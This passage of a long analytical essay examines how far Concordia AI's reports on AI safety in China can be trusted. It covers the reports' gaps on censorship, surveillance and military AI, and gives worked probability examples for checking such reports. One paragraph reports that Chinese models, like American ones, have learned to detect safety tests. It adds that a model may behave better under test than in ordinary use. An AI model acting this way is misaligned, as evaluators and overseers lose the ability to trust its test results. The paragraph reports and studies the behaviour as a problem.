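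Chinese rules are not the only cause of such refusals. HRIC also cites a study of ten leading models, some from outside China, by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. Models made outside China can apparently learn similar refusals from their training material, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a regulator required it.

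Outside accounts are selective too. HRIC's summary mainly covers political control and leaves out deception, self-replication and biological weapons, all of which officials mentioned in their 2024 standard. Someone who read only HRIC might conclude that AI safety in China just means censorship, while someone who read only Concordia might mistake the political rules for a technical detail. Neither account is false, but a reader needs both to understand what a Chinese developer has to test before launch.

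CSET's December 2025 overview also found that the standards body had recently become less transparent and often delayed publication. The main national standard, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), is an example. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025 but did not put the text online until 30 June, four months before it took effect. They also finalized the standard on training data that April, but when CSET published its translation of the draft, it had found no full public text of the final version.

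### Surveillance, Xinjiang and military AI

Concordia AI explained in 2024 why it left out autonomous weapons, but it gave no such explanation for surveillance or for policing in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghur minority lives. The words "surveillance" and "Xinjiang" don't appear in the text of the slides. The titles and summary lines of the seven newsletter posts that Concordia published between late May and mid-August 2026 don't mention either subject, though the posts themselves may.

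These are major subjects abroad. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), from an Australian institute that advises its government on defence and security, covers what China's newest AI systems mean for human rights. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), Lopez and Ottinger ask how the state will use AI to enforce a law that took effect that summer. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce it on such a scale. HRIC describes a technique from a Chinese police university that reads a phone's faint electromagnetic signals to work out which apps its owner is using, even if the phone is locked or offline.

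Concordia's focus on frontier models explains much of the difference. A camera that recognizes faces is a narrow system, and a British report on frontier risk would probably leave it out too. That focus is a weaker explanation for leaving out the state's use of a frontier model.

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to HRIC's report for that month. Anthropic believed the operation was based in China and aligned with the government. Misuse of a leading general-purpose model falls within Concordia's scope.

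The disclosure came too late for the 2026 edition, which covers the year to June, but the 2027 edition could include it. In the earlier editions, the potential misusers of AI are usually non-state actors. The 2023 summary reports the Chinese government's interest in keeping AI from "extremist groups", and the 2024 edition cites a statement by scientists about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. These editions don't include a government's misuse of AI against its own citizens among the dangers.

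But Concordia has mentioned limits on the state. Its spring 2026 newsletter summarized a proposed "AI Basic Law" by scholars at Nanjing University. The draft would prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance" and has four articles that constrain the government's own use of AI. Concordia reported both points to its English readers without comment. The state could still allow itself a lot of surveillance under this ban, since it decides what is unlawful, but the summary shows that Concordia's publications can mention the subject.

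Although the reports exclude weapons, they do cite military sources. In 2024 Concordia cited an engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. He had written that losing control of AI could threaten humanity's existence. Concordia explained that this was a brief point in an article mainly about political, military, cyber and economic security. The spring 2026 newsletter lists a paper on safeguards from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, again without comment. The reports therefore include what people in military institutions write about safety but leave out what the army does with AI, which makes those institutions look more concerned with risk than they might in a fuller account.

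### Disputes, incidents and public opinion

The reports don't describe any disputes among China's leaders over AI. Concordia came closest in 2024, when it discussed an essay by the science minister, Yin Hejun, who had written that "development is the greatest security" and also called for "equal emphasis on development and governance". Concordia acknowledged the "complexity and ambivalence" of such views but treated the two positions as parts of a single policy, under a heading which stated that China doesn't see AI development and safety as a trade-off. It didn't examine whether different ministries had conflicting aims.

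The reports do cover open disagreement among experts. Concordia's spring 2026 newsletter covered the Nanjing proposal alongside two articles in state media, which argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a national AI law and that such a law would be too rigid. Readers could see that the question was unsettled, but not who in the leadership was on which side, something foreign analysts seldom know either.

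Concordia's 2024 edition includes no unpublished accidents and describes no near miss at a named Chinese laboratory, such as a leak, a failed test or a model that behaved dangerously in training. SemiAnalysis has the same gap because it too counted what companies had published. This limits what readers can learn from Concordia, but the same limit applies to an analyst in California.

Public opinion is a better test, because a cautious author can discuss polls without discussing politics. Concordia was frank about the polls' poor quality, and marked its conclusions with asterisks to warn readers that no poll had a fully representative sample. The only new poll came from The Paper, a state-backed outlet. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that continued development might lead to loss of control, but over two-thirds of them were under 35 and nobody had explained what "loss of control" meant.

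The report doesn't mention that people in China might be careful about what they tell a state-backed pollster. It does describe The Paper as "notable in the past for investigative work", and readers who know the Chinese press will probably infer from "in the past" that The Paper now does less of that work.

The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) warns policymakers not to take the lack of open protest against AI in China as a sign that the public agrees, because the authorities have silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who would challenge it. HRF is an American campaigning organization and hasn't measured opinion itself, but it identifies a reason for doubt that Concordia's discussion of sampling doesn't cover.

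### How the reports describe China and the United States

Concordia's tone is calm and mostly neutral, but it tends slightly to take official statements as good news. It often follows a criticism with a hopeful interpretation. In 2023 Concordia wrote that China's regulatory tools weren't being used on frontier risks but "could be employed that way in the future". In 2024, after explaining that nobody could verify Ant Group's claim about its ethics staff, it suggested that the claim might show Chinese companies had an incentive to improve, though it could equally show that they had an incentive to advertise.

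The most generous interpretation is of an article that the Ministry of State Security posted in January 2024. The article listed AI among areas of "non-traditional security", along with space and the deep sea. Concordia took the phrase to suggest "increased interest in international cooperation". That may be right, but an intelligence service might also use the phrase to extend its own remit. A few lines earlier, Concordia had quoted the minister calling tools like ChatGPT "an important tool for cognitive and public opinion warfare". That quotation supports a darker interpretation, which Concordia did not draw.

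Concordia wrote in 2024 that China "continues to position itself in support of Global South interests", meaning those of developing countries. "Position itself" is more careful wording than either supporters or opponents of Beijing would use, since it describes how China presents itself without endorsing the claim. American critics describe similar diplomacy quite differently. Wong and Fedasiuk describe Chinese diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive, and consider it a threat to America's lead in technology. When China launched a 29-country AI organization in July 2026, HRIC saw an attempt by the party to shape the world's rules for AI.

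The newsletters contain other small signs of distance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) said the China AI Safety and Development Association was "framed as" China's counterpart to foreign institutes. *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) described a contrast between Chinese aid to developing countries and "what China views as US-led tech protectionism". The words "what China views" attribute the complaint to Beijing. The same passage noted that details of the Chinese programme "remain sparse". *AI Safety in China #5* concluded that "development remains the main emphasis" in policies that contained some safety provisions.

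The reports contain little criticism of the United States. In 2024 Concordia called the UN resolution initiated by Washington a "landmark". It quoted both American and Chinese officials on the planned AI talks. After Xi met Trump in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported Xi's remark about "good prospects for cooperation" on AI, noted that he hadn't elaborated, and added that the American side hadn't acknowledged discussing AI at all. It made little of that omission, which it could have used to blame Washington.

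Concordia is similarly optimistic but careful when it counts research. In 2024 it listed 11 key Chinese safety groups, down from 13 the year before, explaining that it had raised its threshold to three relevant papers in a year. It inferred from prizes and citation rankings that the groups were probably doing good work, but called these measures "incomplete and lagging". The same edition found nearly 15 papers a month, up from six, and later figures in EconoTimes show continued growth. But a safety paper makes a company's model safer only if the company uses it.

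The text of the slides in the 2024 edition doesn't mention American export controls on advanced chips, though these were among China's main grievances at the time and clearly relevant to a report on AI in China. This omission goes against any simple theory of bias towards Beijing.

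## Whether the gaps come from fear, choice or advocacy

The omission of US export controls shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a gap. No Chinese law forbids criticism of American policy, and officials in Beijing would have welcomed it. Perhaps the authors thought that chips belonged in a different report. The near-silence about censorship and state surveillance is harder to explain as an innocent choice about what to cover.

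A gap in a report has at least four possible causes. The law may forbid the material, the authors may leave it out from caution, it may fall outside the subject they chose, or it may weaken a case they want to make. Two of these causes can also combine. Each should leave evidence in reports written abroad, in interviews, and in the work of Chinese authors who have more official protection.

| If the cause is | Reports from abroad should | Concordia's staff, in foreign interviews, should | Chinese authors with official posts should |
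|---|---|---|---|
| A legal ban | cover the subject | avoid it there too | avoid it too |
| Caution | cover it | say a little more, if talk feels safer than print | write more freely, if their posts protect them |
| Choice of subject | leave it out too | answer readily when asked | cover it if it is their field |
| The wish to persuade | cover it | steer back to their own case | cover it if it helps theirs |

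### Frontier risk reports from abroad

The closest foreign counterpart to Concordia's reports is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Its risk chapters cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. No chapter deals with military AI or surveillance. The writers explain that they narrowed their scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped privacy, bias, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They leave human rights and fairness mainly to other assessments, such as a UN scientific panel's.

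A report chaired from Montreal therefore has much the same outline as Concordia's, which suggests that Concordia left out weapons because of its choice of subject. But both outlines come from the 2023 summit in Britain, where governments commissioned the international report. Concordia based its 2024 scope on the same summit. China took part, and ministers may have found it easier to agree about terrorists and AI escaping human control than about how their own armies and police use AI.

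The two reports also share people. Ng is in the international report's writing group, two of its senior advisers are at Tsinghua, and China has a nominee on its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion. Still, the writers sent their drafts to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, which gave them their own reasons to be tactful.

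Bengio and colleagues list the use of AI tools in cyber operations by "state-associated groups", which AI companies have reported, among the year's main developments. Concordia's earlier editions mostly cover only non-state actors. Misuse by states also fits within a report on frontier risk, so Concordia's choice of subject doesn't fully explain why its reports cover such misuse so little.

### Tse on an American podcast

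Tse's long interview with Cognitive Revolution, recorded in September 2025, gives some idea of what he will say publicly. He spoke frankly about the economy, saying that youth unemployment had risen, that many people worried AI would take their jobs, and that he was often surprised by how little governments were doing about it. He also mentioned a local protest against self-driving cars without being asked about protests, which are the subject Chinese censors are most likely to remove from social media.

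Tse said no more about political control than Concordia's reports do. Chinese rules require at least 96% of a chatbot's answers to a set of test questions to be acceptable to the authorities, and the host was surprised that officials would tolerate even 4% of answers that displeased them. Tse replied that companies had called perfectly truthful output technically infeasible, so the regulators had relaxed their draft. He then described a Beijing rule that stops hospitals from letting chatbots write prescriptions without human involvement. Neither point concerns political speech. The host was careful too, and told Tse he was choosing his words "given the fact that you're there and I'm here". The host never asked directly about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, so the interview can't show how Tse would have answered.

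Tse also did not directly answer a question about the military. The host said that many American officials assume China will militarize AI regardless of what it does to protect its own people. Tse answered that Chinese companies release their leading models openly, that the private sector, not the government, builds them, and that the top researchers in both countries mostly know one another. He called the fear of secret development "just not grounded in the reality". The host later objected that open models don't reveal what a government and a company might be doing together in a data centre.

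Tse went further than the 2024 slides mostly on points that favoured China. He said that Chinese industry saw American export controls as an attempt to stifle the country's progress, and that the controls could deny ordinary people a better life and hinder cooperation on shared risks. He described Chinese AI policy as more continuous and coherent than American policy, and perhaps less open to capture by commercial interests.

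He was also gentler on DeepSeek than Concordia had been in 2024. The host raised a complaint by Anthropic's chief executive that DeepSeek's R1 model had very few safeguards against questions about biological weapons. Tse acknowledged that the vast majority of Chinese companies had published no test results on weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, and suggested that the burden of meeting existing rules left them little appetite for extra work. But he also cited DeepSeek's paper in Nature, which rated R1's safety as comparable to that of other leading models. In Concordia's own tests, he said, DeepSeek's models had gone from refusing about 11% of harmful biology prompts to refusing over half within a few months. He warned against judging anyone by a single measure.

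*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much blunter. It says that DeepSeek "did no documented safety testing whatsoever" before releasing a later model, V3.2, and that none of the leading Chinese companies has published a safety policy.

The interview is consistent with Tse being cautious about the state and wanting to persuade Americans. It gives little support to the idea that he has criticisms he shares only with foreigners. But he spoke from Beijing, under his own name, in a recording that any official could play, so he had about as much reason to be cautious as in print. A former employee who had settled abroad would be a better witness.

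### Authors with official posts

Gueorguiev, Shao and Crabtree's research suggests that people with official connections censor themselves less. In AI policy, such people do seem to cover more subjects. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at a state university, has published a call for measures on military AI and cyber stability. Authors in China can therefore write about the subject, at least as a matter for diplomacy, but that freedom would not extend to an inventory of what the army is buying.

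Authors with posts don't seem to criticize the Chinese state any more freely, and the two cited here were disputing American views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, much as Tse does, that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue and that people abroad overlook this. Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser, spoke in April 2026 on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in the US Capitol. He called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026).

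We can't learn much about caution from this comparison. In any country, a senior professor with a diplomatic role, like Xue, would probably speak on more subjects than a consultant. Tse also holds official posts, so Concordia is a poor example of an author without protection.

### The Time article

Comparing two Concordia texts is more informative, because Chinese law and the risks of offending officials apply to both. *The State of AI Safety in China* is a survey, while Tse's *Time* article of 13 August 2025 argues for the conclusion in its title, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*

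Tse calls it wrong and dangerous to argue that America can neglect AI safety because China does, and lists evidence to the contrary:

- Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session in April 2025 that warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI.
- The national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments before launch and had recently removed over 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.
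- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
- The number of technical papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in a year.

Readers can check most of this. Longterm Wiki's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously* reproduces the opening paragraphs, in which four of the links lead to Chinese government pages and two to Concordia's own 2025 report.

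The facts are less reassuring than they sound, because an American who reads about safety assessments and banned products will probably think of dangerous capabilities, whereas China's assessments deal mainly with content, much of it political. Concordia itself had made this point in 2024, but the article's opening paragraphs don't mention it. Fear can't explain the omission, since Concordia had already published the point under the same laws. Limited space and the wish to win an argument are better explanations.

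Tse's boldest claim is that Chinese leaders see safety as "a prerequisite" and not a constraint. He bases it on Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Two months before Tse made this claim, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA listed China's "development-focused domestic agenda" among the challenges for those working on safety, and treated the top leaders' commitment to frontier safety as an open question.

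Tse was open about the article's purpose. He told Cognitive Revolution that Concordia wanted to "communicate the message" that a lot was happening in China, and that he had pitched the piece to Time's editor himself. In the same interview he added a qualification missing from the article, that Chinese companies' safety practices appeared to be "primarily geared towards" the risks listed in existing regulation. Ng had been equally open in a May 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*. She began by describing "influential voices" who said that China didn't care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them.

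### The case for suspicion

Concordia depends on a licence and on committee seats, so it has good reason to leave out whatever would anger officials most. A reader can suspect such omissions without believing that anyone in the government gives Concordia orders, and there is no public evidence that anyone does. What it publishes may be accurate, but foreigners who don't notice the omissions will think the Chinese system safer than it is.

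Selection makes it harder to tell why a report has gaps. A Beijing group that wrote about frontier AI as a tool of repression would probably lose its licence or never find a client, and few people abroad would read its work. Foreigners can read Concordia's reports partly because officials tolerate what it publishes.

Its message is also useful to Chinese diplomats, because if China takes safety seriously, Americans have less reason to restrict its access to chips or race against it. The message evidently persuades people. Cognitive Revolution's host, who had not yet been to China, told his listeners that Tse's account should give them the courage to put the burden of proof on anyone who cited China to justify reckless plans.

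Sam Lyman makes a related accusation in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's paper. He argues that three foreign influences feed American opposition to AI data centres: Chinese and Russian state media, non-profits funded by the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and grants from foreign billionaires. He presents the Sanders panel as the culmination of this campaign. The only Chinese AI experts he accuses are Xue and another panellist, Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He doesn't mention Concordia or Tse.

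The institute has an interest in the matter. It promotes policies that "support Bitcoin's growth", according to the news site Domino Theory, and has spent two years arguing for American leadership in computing infrastructure. The paper attacks a proposed moratorium on new data centres. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who publicly mocked the Sanders panel.

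This doesn't make Lyman's facts wrong. Xue does hold a government post, and anyone can look up the state media articles and interviews that Lyman lists for both men. But these show where the two professors publish and what they argue, not whether anyone told them what to say. Lyman himself leaves it to investigators to find out whether his three streams of influence formally coordinate.

Domino Theory faults the paper for lacking rigorous independent investigation. It cites the technology scholar Samm Sacks, who thinks Chinese state media are probably exploiting arguments that already exist in America. It also describes an opposing campaign, in which a non-profit linked to technology executives pays influencers to promote AI and stoke fears about China.

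If Lyman applied his method to Concordia, he would find that the Beijing company's arguments overlap with official ones. He would find a similar overlap in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in July that engagement could make both countries' systems safer and show each side which precautions the other was taking or neglecting. A column in Jewish World Review that September also favoured talks but rejected the idea that Americans should trust Beijing.

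Both governments have since moved toward dialogue on AI, so a call for it now suits the White House about as well as it suits Beijing. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), a newsletter article from an American think tank, reports that after Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents.

### The case for Concordia

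Concordia's defenders can point out that it discloses consulting fees, criticises Chinese companies and publishes poor safety scores for their models. It also cites public documents, so a reader who distrusts its judgement can still check its facts.

Concordia's advocacy is just as visible. Tse argued his case in an American magazine under his own name and job title, and Concordia reposted the opening in its newsletter. A group trying to pass off Beijing's views as neutral research would be unwise to publicize its opinions this way. On this reading, the omissions are a condition of working in Beijing. An organization that refused to make them would have to leave, and foreigners would then know less about AI safety in China.

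This is a good defence against the charge of deception, but it doesn't show that Concordia's account of China is complete. Officials tolerate criticism of companies, so criticising them may carry little risk for Concordia. An author who cites only public documents can still choose which ones to include.

### Evidence that separates the two readings

The question of a slowdown provides better evidence, because Beijing's position on it visibly differs from Concordia's message. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed as fearmongering a call from several American AI leaders for slower development, and Chinese state media labelled the call a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. Officials also had their own worries about AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the state security minister's essay that month listed six principal risks,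 one of them to the security of the political regime.

A month later, Maxwell reports, Tse and Ng were in the United States discussing how countries might coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. A group that only repeated the official line would have dismissed the subject, so the visit is evidence that Concordia isn't a mouthpiece. That evidence is limited, because discussing a slowdown isn't the same as advocating one, and a government may be glad to have private citizens explore an idea it rejects in public. The visit also doesn't rule out the milder charge that Concordia protects itself by leaving things out.

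That charge depends on whether caution or advocacy explains the silence about the state's own conduct, and the silence alone doesn't settle this. Concordia's published work is better evidence. It has repeatedly reported the lack of published safety tests at Chinese companies, which is safe to write about, but it barely describes the political content of the safety standards, which is risky to write about. Both facts weaken Tse's case in Time, so reports written as advocacy would omit both. Caution is therefore the likelier explanation for the reports, while advocacy better explains the Time article.

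The 2027 edition will be another test, because it could include the suspected Chinese intelligence operation that misused Anthropic's Claude models. If Concordia describes the case and repeats Anthropic's attribution, it is less cautious about the state than its earlier editions suggest. If it leaves the case out but covers other misuse of leading models from the same months, its choice of subject won't explain the omission.

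## How to check and weigh what a report says

Few readers have time to compare everything an organization has published. Most only want to know whether they can believe one statement in one report, and they can usually find out in six steps:

1. Identify the author's legal position.
2. Sort each claim by type.
3. Trace it to the Chinese original.
4. Find an account by someone outside Chinese jurisdiction.
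5. List what a free author would have covered.
6. Weigh whatever is still in doubt.

Taking the steps in this order saves work because many statements in a report like Concordia's restate a public document, and a reader who finds that document at the third step can skip the remaining steps.

### The author's legal position

The first thing to check is where the authors live, which matters more than where the publisher has its office. It also helps to know which country registered the publisher, who pays it, and which officials could take away its licence or its authors' jobs. When several people sign a report, the one most exposed to legal or political pressure probably limits what all of them can write.

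Readers abroad used to be able to answer some of these questions from company records. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, reports that Qichacha, a large Chinese company database, lost its foreign users in 2022 or 2023, and that its rival Aiqicha now blocks visitors from outside the mainland. Readers abroad often have to rely on what a publisher discloses about itself.

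Living outside China doesn't remove all the pressure. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, surveyed 362 China scholars in Japan. Of these, 27.1% had met obstacles in their research, such as archives that turned them away or Chinese authorities who approached their contacts, and 43.2% considered political sensitivity when advising graduate students. Specialists in literature and philosophy had less trouble than social scientists, whose work is closer to AI policy.

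An author's legal position suggests which subjects the author may avoid. It is no reason to think that the published statements are false.

### Sorting the claims

A report might contain a sentence like this invented one: "China's new framework covers loss of control, its researchers are publishing more safety papers, and leaders who take the danger seriously will probably require tests next year." It combines claims about a public document, the number of papers and leaders' intentions with a forecast. A reader could confirm in ten minutes what the framework covers, but might never find out what the leaders think.

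| Type of claim | Independent check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Public document | Translations by CSET, DigiChina or ChinAI | Translators choose texts that interest foreigners |
| Count of papers | The preprint server arXiv | It lacks most work in Chinese and whatever companies keep to themselves |
| Company conduct | Model tests run abroad | They measure the model, not what the company did before launch |
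| Official intention | Foreign reporting and other governments' statements | Reporters often rely on unnamed sources, and governments have aims of their own |
| Forecast | The outcome | It comes late, and a vague forecast can't fail |

Claims about companies often need to be split further, because anyone can check whether a company published a safety test, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it ran one. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis counted 813 Chinese model releases with no safety disclosure, but that count doesn't show whether the companies tested those models.

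### Finding the Chinese original

A reader can see from the original text whether a rule is a draft or final, whether it binds companies or only advises them, and which harms its drafters meant by *anquan*. The Chinese title of the December 2024 safety pledge, for example, uses only that word, but the companies' English version promised "AI safety and security", as the China Media Project points out. Someone reading only the English might think the signatories had named two separate concerns.

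Links to Chinese government pages often fail. In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official government websites through home internet connections in 14 places. The share that opened was 91.3% from Shanghai, 66.4% from Hong Kong, and 46.7% from the Netherlands.

A dead link may not be a sign of concealment. Brussee found deliberate blocking on only about 10% of the sites, while around 40% mostly seem to have failed because of poor network connections. On those figures, roughly one in five of the unreachable sites was blocked on purpose. Some of the blocked sites are important, such as the Chinese-language site of the Supreme People's Court, which has been closed to foreign visitors since September 2023. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* names geopolitical tension as a principal reason why Chinese data are disappearing, but not the only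 one.

A reader whose link fails can try a connection through Hong Kong, search for the exact Chinese title, or look in the Internet Archive. An archived copy can also show what was later cut from a page. After a UN report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government web pages in 2022, the authorities took several of them offline and reposted them without the sensitive parts, according to Brussee. Anyone who relies on such a page should save a dated copy.

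Readers who don't know Chinese depend on translators, who can't translate everything. Jeffrey Ding lets readers of ChinAI vote on what to translate. In one round he hoped they would choose the article "The People who Resist AI", but they overwhelmingly chose a CAICT research report, and he translated the first half. The China AI Bulletin monitors government filings, standards and laboratory releases for people who work on international AI coordination and competition. Much of the material available in English therefore reflects what foreign specialists already care about.

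Translators may also know the authors whose work a reader wants to check. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford, has a profile page for Concordia's Jason Zhou. That is a reason to have someone compare an important passage with the Chinese, though not to distrust DigiChina's translations.

To check a count of papers, a reader needs the list behind it. Concordia published the database and rules for its 2024 count, so a reader can redo some of the sums. For example, the list of key research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* got shorter that year because Concordia removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

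The definitions matter more than the arithmetic. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on at least three frontier safety papers. The "Chinese" groups included Microsoft's laboratory in Asia and ByteDance, whose relevant research came from people based in the United States. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who wants to know how much safety research goes on inside Chinese companies would have to leave both out. The reader could then check ten randomly chosen papers on arXiv to see how strictly Concordia applied the word "safety".

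### Accounts from outside China

A second account helps only if its author learned the facts separately, but many foreign articles on AI safety in China cite Concordia. Scott Singer of Carnegie and Concordia's Ng also both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the China Media Project, two scientists who had contributed to China's content standards had also written a paper with Singer and his colleague Matt Sheehan. Such contacts are normal in a small field, and outsiders would know much less without them, but they make agreement among these people weaker evidence than it seems.

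Tests of the models are the most independent check. In July 2026 the British and American government testing centres jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. CAISI (2026), the American centre, reported that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. If a Beijing author had called those safeguards weak, this finding would be good evidence for the claim.

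The comparison measures ability and would not show that American safeguards are better, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see what those models could do at full strength. Kimi's overall score came from a single set of 41 tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run.

Foreign tests are scarce as well. According to Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*, the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. Most claims about Chinese models therefore can't be checked against an official American test.

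CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and its choice of measures reflects this. When it evaluated an earlier Kimi model, it also scored how closely the answers matched Communist Party talking points. One way to allow for a tester's interests is to look for a source with opposite interests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek admitted to a gap of three to six months in its own paper, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the American think tank CFR. The two had opposite interests, so their agreement is strong evidence that V4 was behind. Either self-interest or different methods could explain why their estimates differ.

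A good score on any model test is also weaker evidence now, wherever the test was run, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American models.

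Ratings of company conduct depend heavily on what companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, credited China's Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks. It also found that outside reviews of leading Chinese and American models were "far from independent".

Officials' actions are usually better evidence of their intentions than their statements. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* reasons that because officials allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, they did not consider any of these releases an unacceptable risk. However, officials may also allow something because they haven't yet agreed on a policy.

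Later events can also help readers judge a report's interpretation. In 2025 Concordia AI suggested that Xi's remark to Trump about AI might show interest in continuing bilateral talks. The following May, it reported that China and the United States had launched an AI dialogue. The launch makes Concordia AI's interpretation more plausible, but Xi may have changed his mind in between.

It is worth writing down forecasts with their dates, because authors tend to remind readers of the ones that came true rather than the ones that didn't. In spring 2026, for example, after the standards committee TC260 proposed eight new standards for AI agents, Concordia AI said a basic security framework was the most likely to come out soon, which is specific enough to be proved wrong.

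### What a free author would have covered

It is best to write this list before going back to the report being checked, whose table of contents would otherwise shape it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good source for technical dangers. Human rights groups such as HRIC (2026) cover political control, and Remler covers military use and espionage. The reader can then cross off topics that the report being checked openly excludes, that lie outside its subject, or that nobody outside the government could know about, which may leave only a few gaps.

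The list can also be biased. Remler counts the low prices of Chinese models among the dangers, because they could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That is a reasonable worry in Washington, but a Beijing author with complete freedom might still leave it out of a report on AI safety. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, which Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency hosts, stresses how Chinese models can help governments elsewhere control information. A good test for each item is whether a similar report on Britain or Japan would cover it.

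### How much silence proves

The last step is to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are illustrations, and nobody has measured how often real authors behave this way.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a regulator secretly delayed a certain model. A Beijing author then publishes a report that doesn't mention a delay. Assume that an author under such constraints would not mention a delay 90% of the time if it had happened, and 100% of the time if it hadn't.

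Among 1,000 such models, the regulator would delay 200, and the author would keep quiet about 180 of those. The author would also say nothing about a delay for the 800 models that had none. So the author would be silent about 980 models, of which 180, or about 18%, were delayed. That is close to the reader's starting estimate of 20%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the silence.

A free author who knew the same facts might stay silent about only 30% of delays. That author would mention no delay for 60 of the 200 delayed models and for all 800 of the others. About 7% of those 860 models were delayed, so this author's silence is a fairly good sign that there was no delay.

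In both cases silence makes the delay less likely. Constraint makes the Beijing author's silence nearly uninformative, so the reader should stay close to the original estimate of 20% and look for other evidence. Raising the estimate to 50% because the author "couldn't have said it anyway" wrongly treats silence as evidence of a delay.

An omission is stronger evidence of official pressure when the author used to cover the subject. Suppose an author normally reviews every new model from one company, but skips 5% of them by chance when officials haven't objected and 50% when they have. A missing review is then ten times as likely if officials objected. A reader who had put the chance of an objection at 10% should raise it to about 53%.

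But the subject must really have disappeared. In 2025 Ding compared several updates of CAICT's safety tests and concluded that their scope was shrinking. The first round had been fairly comprehensive, but a later update reported only on hallucinations (false statements that models make up). He repeated the point in a later issue of ChinAI, then found that CAICT had also published detailed tests of coding models, and told readers he had been wrong. Ding made this mistake even though he reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, so a reader who relies on English summaries could easily make it too.

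### Criticism and praise

Suppose a reader gives even odds that a company neglected a safety test, and a Beijing author then reports that it did. If such an author would publish that criticism 40% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, the criticism is eight times as likely to be published when it is true. The reader should now be about 89% sure that the company neglected the test.

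Praise is much weaker evidence. An author who depends on good relations might praise a company's testing 80% of the time when the testing was good, and 50% of the time when it wasn't. Praise is then only 1.6 times as likely when the testing was good, so a reader who was 50% confident that it was good would become about 62% confident.

Criticism in these reports is valuable, even when officials permit it, because the author would seldom publish it if it were false. For example, Concordia's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports consistently low risk for the GPT and Claude models, but early spikes in risk for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. A Chinese group had little to gain by inventing that difference.

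Criticism is weaker evidence if the author has a reason to attack the company, such as a contract with its rival. If false criticism appeared 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio would drop to two to one and the reader would be only 67% sure. Three newsletters that all cite the same test count as one piece of evidence, so multiplying their ratios would make the reader too confident.

A reader needs to allow for these limits only when a claim has to be taken on trust. If Concordia reports that a standard requires developers to check 4,000 samples, a reader can look up the number in the standard, and it doesn't matter where the author is based. Readers who discount everything from Beijing equally, including dates and quotations, end up less well informed than if they had checked the source.

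### Chinese sources are not all alike

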